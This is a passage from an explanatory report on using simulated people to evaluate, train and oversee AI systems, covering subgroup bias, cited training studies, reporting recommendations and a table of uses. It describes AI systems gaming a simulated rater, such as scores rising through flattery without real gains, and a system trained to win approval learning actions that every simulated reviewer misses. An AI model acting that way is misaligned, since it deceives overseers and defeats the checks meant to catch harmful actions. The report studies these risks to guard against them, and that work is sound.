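A simulator's overall index may not show whether it is good enough for a particular purpose. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, while groups of people compared with each other scored 87.4. But when the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people. GPT-4o could therefore be adequate for estimating how often this agent succeeds, but a bad choice for studying how customers write. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the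 highest overall index but was less accurate than GPT-4o on success rates.

An overall success rate can also be accurate because errors cancel. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail part of the same benchmark. The simulated users made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. They were worst as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer could overlook problems that mainly affect these speakers.

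### Optimizing against a simulated rater

Once developers start optimizing a system for a simulated rater's scores, the rater's past agreement with people becomes a poor guide to how accurate those scores are. Suppose each score is an output's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On ordinary outputs, the scores correlate with quality at 0.71 and the average error is zero. If the developer generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that output scores 4.6 points above the mean on average, but its true quality is only 2.3 points above. A bias correction estimated from ordinary outputs would be zero, so it would not remove this overestimate.

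In this example, the chosen output is still much better than average because the errors are random. If the rater's errors follow a pattern, such as favoring flattery, training can raise the score without improving quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training changes which outputs a system produces, so a rater that was accurate on the old outputs may be wrong about the new ones.

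Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this with real people. They trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulated users. The same AI judges scored every copy, and only the simulated user changed. One was a model prompted to play a person, and another was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

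The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored higher in training, but in a study with 283 people it beat the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58.1% of the time (±3.8). On a separate benchmark of real conversations, using a larger model helped with the fine-tuned version but didn't clearly help with the role-playing one.

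The researchers also found a warning sign that is easy to check, which is a drop in an assistant's performance when it is paired with a different simulator. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing models. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar result for agents trained on tasks with a simulated user. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the training score rose quickly, but performance with a different model as the user rose and then fell. More varied replies prevented this decline.

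Testing with a second simulator won't reveal a bias it shares with the first. *MIMESIS* (2026), which tested its agents on a panel of nine simulated users, acknowledges that models from different families may share biases and that its results might not extend to people.

*UserRL* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, as agents trained with simulated users tended to do better with real ones. But the real users were five computer science PhD students, who sometimes gave the agents hints.

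A simulator's resemblance to people may not predict how well it works for training. UserLM-8B, which uses the same basic recipe as Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the general-purpose models. The tasks and models were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but developers choosing a simulator for training should judge it by how much people like the resulting assistant.

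*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated checks on robots, points out that a bias correction measured on one version of a system would need recalculating after retraining. The same applies to a chatbot, so the human answers used for rectification have to be about the current version's outputs.

### Simulated people in oversight

Simulated people could advise on what an AI system should do, or approve its actions. The main danger in using them as advisers is that a panel can match the overall average while misrepresenting a minority, which is the subgroup problem described earlier. If they approve actions, how they handle the few harmful ones matters most.

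Adding simulated reviewers may not make approval safer. Suppose a human reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions, and reviewers' mistakes are independent. Three reviewers would then all miss a harmful action 0.8% of the time. A simulated reviewer that misses 10% is better than any one of these people, but if three copies miss the same actions, the panel still misses 10%. People also share blind spots, so a real human panel would miss more than 0.8%. But a system trained to win approval could learn to produce actions that every simulated reviewer misses.

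Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of a simulated reviewer when harmful actions are rare. If 1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer that approves everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a simulated reviewer misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions, evaluators would need to test it on about 300 harmful examples and find no misses. The examples should resemble what the current system might do. None of the studies above tested simulated people as approvers, so the reasons for caution are this arithmetic and the training experiments.

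If a decision is legitimate because the people it affects had a say, even accurate predictions of their answers don't replace asking them.

### What to report, and when to ask people

A study that uses simulated judgments in place of people should report:

1. The decision that depends on the result, and how large an error would change it.
2. The model version, prompt, personas, answer format and date.
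3. Who provided the human benchmark, how many people there were, and whether the same people answered twice.
4. The raw scores for the simulator, the human benchmark and simple baselines, with confidence intervals.
5. The average bias in points on the answer scale, overall and for each group that matters to the decision.
6. How many human answers would give an equally accurate result.
7. For a corrected result, how the researchers chose the people, how many didn't reply, and whether the same answers also helped tune the simulator.
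8. Whether anyone trained or selected a system using the simulated rater, and how people judged the latest version.

How much human evidence a use needs depends on the cost of a mistake and on whether a later step would catch it.

| Use | Role for simulated people | Human evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting questions or generating ideas | Replace people at this stage | None yet, if people will test whatever goes forward |
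| Choosing which ideas to test | Rank the ideas | Good rankings on similar ideas in the past, and a human test that includes some low-ranked ideas |
| Publishing an average or choosing between two products | Make a human estimate more precise | A random sample of people answering the same question, large enough for each group reported |
| Training an AI system | Give frequent feedback | Regular human tests of the current version, with a second simulator as a check in between |
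| Approving actions that could cause serious harm | Flag actions for people to examine | A human decision on every such action, flagged or not |
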